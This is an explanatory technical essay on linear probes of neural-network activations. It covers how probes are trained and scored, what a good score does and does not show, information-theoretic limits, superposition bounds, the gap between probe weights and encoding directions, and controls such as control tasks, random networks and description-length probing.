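# Linear probes on model activations: what they show about a neural network and what they cannot show

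## What a linear probe is and what is inferred from it

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen property from the internal state of a neural network, such as a word's part of speech, a city's latitude or the truth of a sentence. The network itself stays fixed while the probe learns. Engineers don't specify what a modern network learns, and the numbers inside it mean little to a human reader, so probes have become a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what networks compute and why they behave as they do. Probes take little compute to train and yield a single score, which measures how well a simple formula predicts the property from the network's internal state. It is much less settled what else the score shows, but people regularly take it as evidence for more, sometimes even for the claim that the probe has explained how the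 network works.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. The vector of numbers that a layer outputs for one input is called an activation. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce an activation for every token at every layer. A sentence of twenty tokens in a model with eighty layers therefore yields 1,600 activations, any of which a researcher could probe. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) studied Meta's Llama-2 family of language models, whose activations contain 4,096 to 8,192 numbers each.

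An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its coordinates. Individual coordinates rarely match anything a person would name, because single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem at length. Fitting a linear probe means finding a direction that combines several coordinates, such that points with the property lie further along it than points without it.

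### Training a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark's work on geography illustrates the procedure. They collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world, and labelled each with its latitude and longitude, the values the probe has to predict. They ran every name through a Llama-2 model, keeping its weights frozen, and saved the activation on the last token of the name at each layer. For each layer they then fitted a regression from activations to coordinates. They scored it on names held out of the fitting, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise much of its training set.

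Training a probe is faster if the activations are saved first. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the paper that gave probes their name, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through their network, but could read saved activations from disk at 6,000 a second.

For a yes-or-no label the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

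Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For example, if an activation has only two numbers, h = (1.2, 0.4), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5. The sigmoid turns this score into a probability of about 0.82 that the property is present. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. Adding (2, −1) to h would raise the score by 5, while adding (1, 2), which is at right angles to w, would leave it at 1.5. The vector w thus gives the probed direction, the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest, and changes to h at right angles to w do not affect the score.

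Training adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and a poor score does not come from an unlucky starting point. For more than two classes, they replace the formula with softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per class and the output is a probability for each class.

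Recent papers fit linear probes in different ways. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a logistic regression at every layer, with a penalty on large weights, using 80% of the data and reports accuracy on the rest. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) first subtracts the average activation and omits the bias term, so the probe is just a direction.

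A cruder method skips the fitting and uses the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones as the direction, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. This is the difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. They justify it by a weakness of logistic regression, which a made-up example illustrates. Suppose that truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along the first axis, and that an unrelated feature, such as sentence length, moves it by a widely varying amount f along the diagonal (1, 1). True statements then sit at (1 + f, f) and false ones at (−1 + f, f). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels f and separates the two groups perfectly, so logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). If f has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is (2, 0). This is the direction in which truth moves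 the activation, but it separates individual statements less well because f still affects the score.

The best classifier and the best estimate of a feature's direction can therefore be different vectors. Marks and Tegmark use the variation within each group to tilt the difference-of-means boundary and recover the lost accuracy on data like the training data. Even without this correction, the difference of means often does well enough. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares several probes on true and false statements. Logistic regression and another linear classifier scored highest, and the difference of means was reasonably accurate. A nonlinear probe did worse than the top two.

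### Reading the score

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off between yes and no. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking without a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two positive examples score 1.5 and 0.2, and two negative ones score 0.4 and −1.0, the positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many examples if the cut-off is badly chosen, which matters when people act on its classifications.

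When the label is a quantity, such as latitude, the probe is a linear regression that outputs w·h + b directly. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The standard measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error of always guessing the average label. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average, and it can be negative on held-out data. For the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes reached an R² of 0.911 on places around the world, 0.864 on places in the United States and 0.359 on places within New York City.

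Whether 0.359 is a good score depends on how well the coordinates can be predicted without the network. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted them from the spelling of the names alone, using counts of short letter sequences. This gave an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.33 for New York City, where the margin of error ran from 0.29 to 0.37. The world probe scores well above its spelling baseline, but the New York probe's score falls within that margin of error and may reflect little more than borough names and street numbers in the text.

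### Choosing a layer and a token

A researcher also has to decide which activations to probe. Some pick a layer by rule of thumb. Others train a probe at every layer, and often at every token position, and keep the best, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes. Choosing the best probe requires a separate portion of the data, because the best of several hundred probes will score well partly by luck.

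Probes often work best on the middle layers of a network. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores climbed through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite middle-layer peaks for sentiment and political perspective. They regard the pattern as unexplained, because existing theory predicts linear structure in the last layer.

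The choice of token matters as much. These models process text from left to right, so they have processed all of "St. Peter's Basilica" only at its last token. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed for the dates of news headlines, and got better scores from a full stop added after the headline than from its last word. Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between a true and a false prompt to see where this changed the model's answer, and also chose closing punctuation, at layer 15 of a 13-billion-parameter model. At the last word of a statement, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

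### Where probes came from

Alain and Bengio used probes to measure how separable image classes were at each layer of an image-recognition network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a probe after the first block of layers got 94% of validation images wrong. The error fell almost without interruption to 31% after the last block. This steady improvement surprised them because training directly rewards linear separability only at the final layer. They also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. The network trained successfully, but no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half. On handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

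Language researchers arrived at the same method at about the same time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Arne Köhn and the other by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight probed a translation network to find out how much syntax it had learned without having syntax built in. Work on sentence vectors followed, and by 2019 the field had a rich catalogue of what activations contain, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

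### What people infer from a good score

Belinkov found that researchers used probe results to infer the "quality" or "readability" of a representation, or how a network achieves its behaviour, often without defining these terms. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that much of this work relies on the strong assumption that a network represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. We can separate the claims by how much they assert, using the Llama-2 location probe as the example.

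The weakest claim is that *the label is decodable*, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict latitude from the activations on held-out data. A held-out score supports this claim if it beats both chance and what can be predicted from the input text alone. Lee and colleagues want every such claim to name the model, layer, property and dataset, because changing any of them can reverse the result. The same name can also refer to different properties. In one study they discuss, "gender" refers to pairs like king and queen, and in another it refers to stereotypes about nurses. Barez and colleagues warn that a low score does not support the claim that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe misses.

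A stronger claim is that *the network gives the label a direction of its own*. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could perform well without one. Suppose the model only marks which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe trained on latitudes could weight each country's marker by that country's latitude and produce a passable world map, though the model would contain no such map. Evidence for a dedicated direction has to rule this out. They tested for it by leaving a whole country out of the training data and then using the probe to locate places there. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to get the relative position of the missing countries right and the absolute position wrong, which Gurnee and Tegmark count as weak evidence for a real direction. Comparing linear probes with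 nonlinear ones also helps test the claim, because networks represent some properties in other shapes. Lee and colleagues, for example, cite work in which the days of the week lie on a circle.

A further claim, that *the network uses the label*, is true if changing only the label information in the activations changes the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the path from input to activation, which a probe examines, from the path from activation to output, which it does not. Testing whether the network uses the label therefore requires an intervention, an experiment that edits activations during a run and measures the change in output. A direction that recovers a label can have little effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode which broader category a term belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, a Chinese open-weight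 model, linear methods often recovered the relation with reasonable accuracy, but the directions they found had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

The most ambitious inference is that *the probe reveals the mechanism*, the steps by which the network computes a quantity and turns it into behaviour. Davies and Khakzar distinguish what a network represents from the algorithm it runs, and a location probe provides evidence only about what is represented. To establish a mechanism, a researcher would have to find the parts of the network that compute latitude from a name and the later parts that use it, then correctly predict what happens when either changes. For this reason, Barez and colleagues hold that probing alone generally falls outside mechanistic interpretability.

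Two other claims fall outside this order, because either could be true or false whatever the network does with the label. One is that *the probe works on new kinds of data*. Held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share its accidental correlations. Sharkey and colleagues see a considerable danger of such correlations because activations have so many dimensions, and they ask for tests under distribution shift, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. A truth probe trained on sentences about cities could be tested on sentences about Spanish vocabulary, or on the same sentences with a "not" inserted. A probe that passes may be good enough for a warning system even if the network never uses the information.

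The other inference is that *the probe's output is worth imitating*. Someone might train a language model to reproduce the output, reward a model for behaviour that scores well, or teach a person to make the same judgements. Ordinary test scores are weak evidence about such an imitator, because none of the test data was produced in an attempt to raise the probe's score. To support this inference, one would have to show that the probe's score still tracks the label once an imitator has been trained on it, and that the imitator improves on some measure that does not depend on the probe.

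## What theory says a successful probe implies

A network computes each layer from its input alone, so no layer can hold information about a label that the input lacks. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory about mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If T is the label, S the input sentence and R the activations that the network computes from S, then

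I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this inequality to the language model BERT. They assumed that BERT never produces the same activation for two different sentences, which is a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences and the activations lie in a continuous space. If it holds, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain at least as much information about the label as the sentence does. By the inequality they cannot contain more, so the two amounts are equal.

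BERT's activations therefore contain information about syntax whenever the sentence itself determines the syntax, and we knew that before training any probe. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as it gives different sentences different activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how much the imperfections of real probes matter. They trained probes with several layers to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT and once from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The probes reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and 0.39 with fastText's vectors, a difference of 4.4% of the total. BERT beat fastText in only five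 of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 4.2% worse. But BERT's activations also identify the word, so they can't contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's vectors do. The probes must have failed to learn from a limited training set how to extract information that was there. Pimentel and colleagues therefore urged researchers to study how easily a probe can extract a property, and to define "easily" rigorously.

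### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. They first fix a family V of predictors, for example all linear probes. The usable information that X holds about Y is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss any predictor in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the correct answer. If V contains every possible function, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information.

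Their main example is an intercepted message in cipher, which holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does. A reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing from it, and decryption makes the information usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, since decryption creates no new information.

A layer of a network can make information usable by a linear probe without adding any. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is positive when they agree. The activation determines the label completely, so the mutual information is one bit. But the best logistic regression gives every example a probability of one half, so the information usable by a linear probe is zero. If the next layer computes the product ab, a linear probe can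 read the label from it, and the usable information rises to one bit. Alain and Bengio's finding that probe error fell through the layers of ResNet-50 fits this description, since information about the image's class cannot increase from one layer to the next.

The R² of a linear regression also measures usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that if V contains linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian spread, the usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the label. The gap between Gurnee and Tegmark's world probe and Garg's spelling baseline is therefore a difference in usable information. It is evidence about the model's processing because it compares what linear regression can extract before and after that processing.

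### Linear or flexible probes

If ease of reading is what matters, a finding is specific to the chosen V. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a flexible probe may compute the feature itself. In the example with a and b, a small neural network trained as a probe would score perfectly by computing the product, even if the network under study never does. We would learn only that a and b are both present, which may also be true of the raw input. Belinkov quotes Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, who gave this reason in a 2018 paper, warning that a complex probe may infer features the network doesn't use.

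A second reason comes from Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a typical layer applies a linear function followed by a simple non-linearity (quoted in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*). A single neuron in the next layer can therefore pick up, in one step, anything a linear probe can read. On this view, a linear probe tests whether information is in a form the rest of the network could readily use.

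Pimentel and colleagues argue that we should always use the best probe we can train. A probe's average loss equals H(T | R), the uncertainty about the labels T that remains given the activations R, plus a nonnegative penalty for the probe's errors. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. They see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and activations that encode the answer. They also doubt that a probe's architecture measures ease of extraction, since a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if it has enough units.

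Pimentel and colleagues' objection is valid against anyone who treats a linear probe's score as the total information in a layer. But by their theorem, that total is the same as in the input sentence, so estimating it more accurately reveals little about the network. They concede that simple probes may show whether information has a structure that later parts of a system can easily use, which is usually what people who train linear probes want to know.

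Even so, whether a linear probe can decode a label is only a rough guide to whether the network can use it. Later layers can compute the product ab from a and b as well as a flexible probe can, so the network may still extract a label that a linear probe misses at one layer. A linear probe may also decode a label that no later neuron uses.

Some researchers avoid choosing a single family of probes. Belinkov describes a proposal by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov to measure the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalizes a probe for its complexity as well as its errors. Pimentel and colleagues argued in a later paper for reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity over a range of probes. The choice of family sometimes makes little difference. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a paper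 on the errors of language models in medicine, compared linear and non-linear probes for predicting whether an answer was correct. The best non-linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.720 for the linear one.

### How many points a linear probe can always separate

Linear probes are simple in form, but in thousands of dimensions they can fit almost any labeling. In a plane, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, as in the earlier example with a and b.

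In d dimensions, a linear probe can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided that the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). To see why, require the probe to output exactly 1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one:

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

Each example contributes one equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. If the n examples are in general position and n ≤ d + 1, the equations are independent, so they have a solution for any labels.

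The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe on them has 4,097 parameters, one weight per dimension plus a bias. Fitting the probe to 2,000 labeled examples means solving 2,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns. However the examples are labeled, some linear probe classifies the whole training set correctly. Training accuracy could be 100% even if a researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin, so it is no evidence that the model represents anything.

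Held-out accuracy avoids this problem because the probe's weights are fixed without using the test labels. If the researcher also assigns the test labels by coin toss, each prediction has an even chance of being right, whatever weights the probe has learned. On 500 test examples, accuracy would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so even 60% would be very unlikely. *Decodable but Not Corrected* reports a comparison of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier sorted the model's failures into three types with 51.5% accuracy, while a random control scored 34.6%, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

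The protection that held-out test data gives against memorisation depends on the test labels being independent of the training labels except through the property of interest. If the same word appears in both sets and always has the same label, a probe can memorise the word's label and score well on the test. Measures such as selectivity control for this.

Limiting the size of the weights also helps. For linear regression with weights of limited size, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the usable information measured on a sample can differ from its true value. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples and does not depend on the number of dimensions. But it is too loose to replace a test set. If activations and labels have length at most 1, then with 2,000 examples and 90% confidence the bound allows an error of about 0.7, while the usable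 information itself cannot exceed 0.5.

### Probe weights and the encoding direction

Suppose a probe passes its held-out test. It is tempting to take its weight vector w as the direction in which the network stores the label, but the two can differ a great deal. Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings, and Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, worked out the linear case. Their simplest example has the same form as the one that separated logistic regression from the difference of means in the previous section:

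h₁ = z + n
h₂ = n

Here z is the signal of interest and n is an independent disturbance, such as a heartbeat that two electrodes both pick up. As before, the best probe is w = (1, −1), while the difference of class means points along h₁ alone. h₂ does not contain z, and the probe gives it weight only because it helps cancel n. Treating the size of each weight as a measure of how strongly z is present would therefore lead to the false conclusion that z is as strong in h₂ as in h₁.

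The useless coordinate can even get the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. The noise in the two coordinates is correlated, with covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The first coordinate has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The optimal linear classifier weights the two coordinates in the ratio 1 to 2, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

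Haufe and colleagues also prove that multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the data gives what they call an activation pattern, the direction in which the data change with the probe's output. In the second example, Σ(1, 2) = (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0), which correctly points along the first coordinate. For linear discriminant analysis, the classical method they use here, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the reverse formula, w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). The weights and the pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rare in real data.

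How this affects the use of a probe depends on the task. The activation in the first example is h = z(1, 0) + n(1, 1), where (1, 0) is the encoding direction of z and (1, 1) is the encoding direction of n. The following table compares three operations along the two candidate directions.

| Operation | Along the weights, (1, −1) | Along the encoding direction, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Read: take the dot product with h | z | z + n |
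| Add the vector to h | raises z by 2 and lowers n by 1 | raises z by 1 |
| Remove the direction from h by projection | leaves (n + z/2, n + z/2) | leaves (0, n) |

The weights are the right choice for reading z, because they filter out the disturbance n, but a poor choice for editing it. Adding them to an activation also changes n, which may affect the network's output independently of z. Removing their direction from the activation makes the original probe's score constant, but both coordinates still vary with z, so a newly trained probe could decode it. Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain-computer interface, which only has to decode a patient's intention accurately, with a surgeon, who has to know where a function is located before cutting.

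*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) finds the same fault in concept activation vectors, the weights of linear classifiers trained to detect concepts in networks. Unrelated features in the training data pull these weights away from the concept's direction. In language models, the difference between the two directions varies from case to case. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the directions given by logistic regression and the difference of means. For compassion, it averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it averaged 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. In *Decodable but Not Corrected*, probe weights and contrastive vectors (average differences between contrasting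 sets of activations) pointed in different directions but classified almost equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%.

According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the difference of means estimates the encoding direction when activations change with the concept along a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. If the true statements in a dataset are longer on average, the difference also reflects length. The difference of means can also steer a model poorly, even when it separates cases well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows. Of the directions compared, a difference of means separated the cases best at layer 12, but adding it to the activations scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful steering and led to refusals and repetition.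 An average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored 0.530. Neither method is guaranteed to find a direction that controls behaviour, so anyone editing activations has to test the direction they use.

### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

The difference between an encoding direction and a probe's weights also bears on how much a network can store. The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions, combines two claims that Garg and colleagues separate. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

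h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its encoding direction. *Linear accessibility* means that for each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within a small error ε of zᵢ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly uses R² to distinguish features that some linear decoder can recover to a set accuracy from those that only a non-linear decoder can.

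A network may need to store far more features than it has dimensions (m > d), which is known as superposition. The feature directions then have to overlap. Multiplying out bᵢ·h gives zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) plus an interference term zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) for every other feature j. A linear probe works if these interference terms stay small in total. Sparsity makes this possible because, if at most k of the m features are active in any one input, only about k terms can interfere at a time.

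If the decoder may be non-linear, results from compressed sensing show that d = O(k log(m/k)) dimensions are enough to recover every feature exactly, where O means "at most proportional to" for large values. The decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation, which no single dot product can do. For linear probes with a fixed error ε, Garg and colleagues prove that O(k² log m) dimensions are enough and that the number required grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k). The number of dimensions needed is thus roughly proportional to k for a non-linear decoder and nearly proportional to k² for linear probes. Ten times as many active features would require about ten times as many dimensions with a non-linear decoder, but between fifty and a hundred times as many with linear probes.

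The upper bound comes from choosing the feature directions at random and using each one as its own probe. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and about (log m)/μ² dimensions are enough to keep every overlap below μ. In the worst case, k overlaps all shift the score in the same direction, so keeping the error within ε requires μ to be at most ε/k, which gives about k²(log m)/ε² dimensions. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, every sufficiently large group of features includes a pair that interferes. By a counting argument, some probe then receives interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the score in the same direction, and an input that activates them together produces an error larger than ε.

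The theorem implies that the number of features a layer can store and linear probes can read still grows exponentially with the layer's dimensions, provided that few features are active at once. The lower bound grows at the same rate when the probe adds a bias and an increasing function such as the sigmoid, so it also covers logistic regression on yes-or-no features. But the theorem also confirms that a network can store a feature as a direction that no linear probe can read reliably, so a probe's failure under superposition doesn't rule out linear storage.

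Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's encoding and probe directions can be nearly perpendicular. They add one large shared vector to all the encoding vectors and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probe vectors. Every probe still recovers its feature, but if the shared vectors are three times as long as the original ones, the cosine between a feature's encoding direction and its probe is only about 0.1. This requires long vectors, because when all of them have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, the two directions must nearly coincide.

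The k² factor comes from requiring the probes to work on every possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that they work with high probability on a given combination, when the feature directions are random. Interference then partly cancels, like the steps of a random walk, and grows with √k rather than k, so O(k log m) dimensions are enough. For example, with 100,000 features of which 20 are active, an allowed error of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no other noise, Vompa's formula gives about 2,700 dimensions, fewer than Llama-3.1-8B has. The random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 88,000 to work on every combination with the same chance of failure.

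The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a linear probe can score well on typical held-out inputs and still fail on particular combinations of features. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", which a decoder must recover without help from familiar co-occurrences, since related features such as Christmas and December may have similar directions. Both theorems also assume that features are stored linearly. Lee and colleagues list findings that don't fit this assumption, including numbers arranged on a spiral during two-digit addition and token positions arranged in concentric layers. The theorems give no guarantee for features like these.

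## Checks on the probe itself: control tasks, baselines and reversed regressions

A probe can score well on held-out data because of the network's processing, but also because of the words in the input or the probe's own training. John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares the network to a camera, which has not learned to recognise objects just because someone can train a classifier on its pictures. Researchers have devised several checks that each rule out one of these competing explanations.

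### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, an early language model whose activation for each word depends on the whole sentence, and English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the same 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and used that label wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sets was labelled an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, because they did not exist during its training, but a probe can still score well by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

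| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random labels, so its advantage on the real task may come from memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a popular remedy that blanks out random parts of a network during training, did not reliably help. In a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

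High selectivity rules out the explanation that the probe could have learned any fixed labelling of words about equally well. It does not show that 26 points of the score came from the network and 71 from memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues also object that control labels are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one control label, so the best strategy on the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. A probe can also affect the result in ways other than memorising, for example by combining clues. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. They suspect that it combined separate signs of "plural" and "name".

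Control accuracy depends on the activations too, because a probe can recall a word's label only if the activation identifies the word. This complicated the results of *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a method that probes the model through a prompt reached 74.48% on a control task. That score would make the method look unselective, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. It was also slightly more accurate on parts of speech with the first layer, at 97.2% compared with 96.6%. The first layer may represent parts of speech better, or, as Hewitt and Liang suggest, words may be easier to identify in that layer and the probe may rely on this.

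Control tasks work on other kinds of data if the random labels are assigned by whatever a probe could memorise there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they must have picked up more than position.

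### Untrained networks

The random-network baseline keeps the real labels but randomises the network's weights. It tests whether the architecture and the input are enough to make the label readable without training. They often are, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that randomly initialised networks make broad families of functions of the input linearly readable.

Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into an untrained network that mixed in context at random. A linear probe on the network's output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. When the probe had a hidden layer, its accuracy was slightly higher on the untrained network, at 97.1% compared with 97.0%. The linear probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on labels assigned to each word at random, differed much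 more. It was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Since word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must have relied on something the layer had learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. In a similar experiment, the paper passes 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and averages the activations over each sentence. A simple probe on these averages still predicts the reviewer's sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. The paper recommends testing every interpretability finding against a randomised network, and also suggests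 milder comparisons, such as re-randomising one block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training. It calls passing such tests a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well even if it beats its random copy.

### The effort needed to learn a label

Probes can all reach about 97% accuracy even when the labels are much harder to extract from some activations than from others. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

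In their *online code*, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the i-th probe gives to the correct labels of the next block. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and two probes both end up giving the right answer a probability of 0.9, which costs 0.15 bits per label. If one gets there after 10 labels and the other needs 500, guessing at one bit per label until then, the totals are about 160 and 576 bits. Their final accuracy could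 be identical.

A second method, the *variational code*, adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units. Voita and Titov ran both methods on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the control labels and 173 for the real ones. After pruning, the hidden layers had 33 and 49 units for the real task, compared with 214 and 137 for the control task. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the control task, but none had a shorter code for it.

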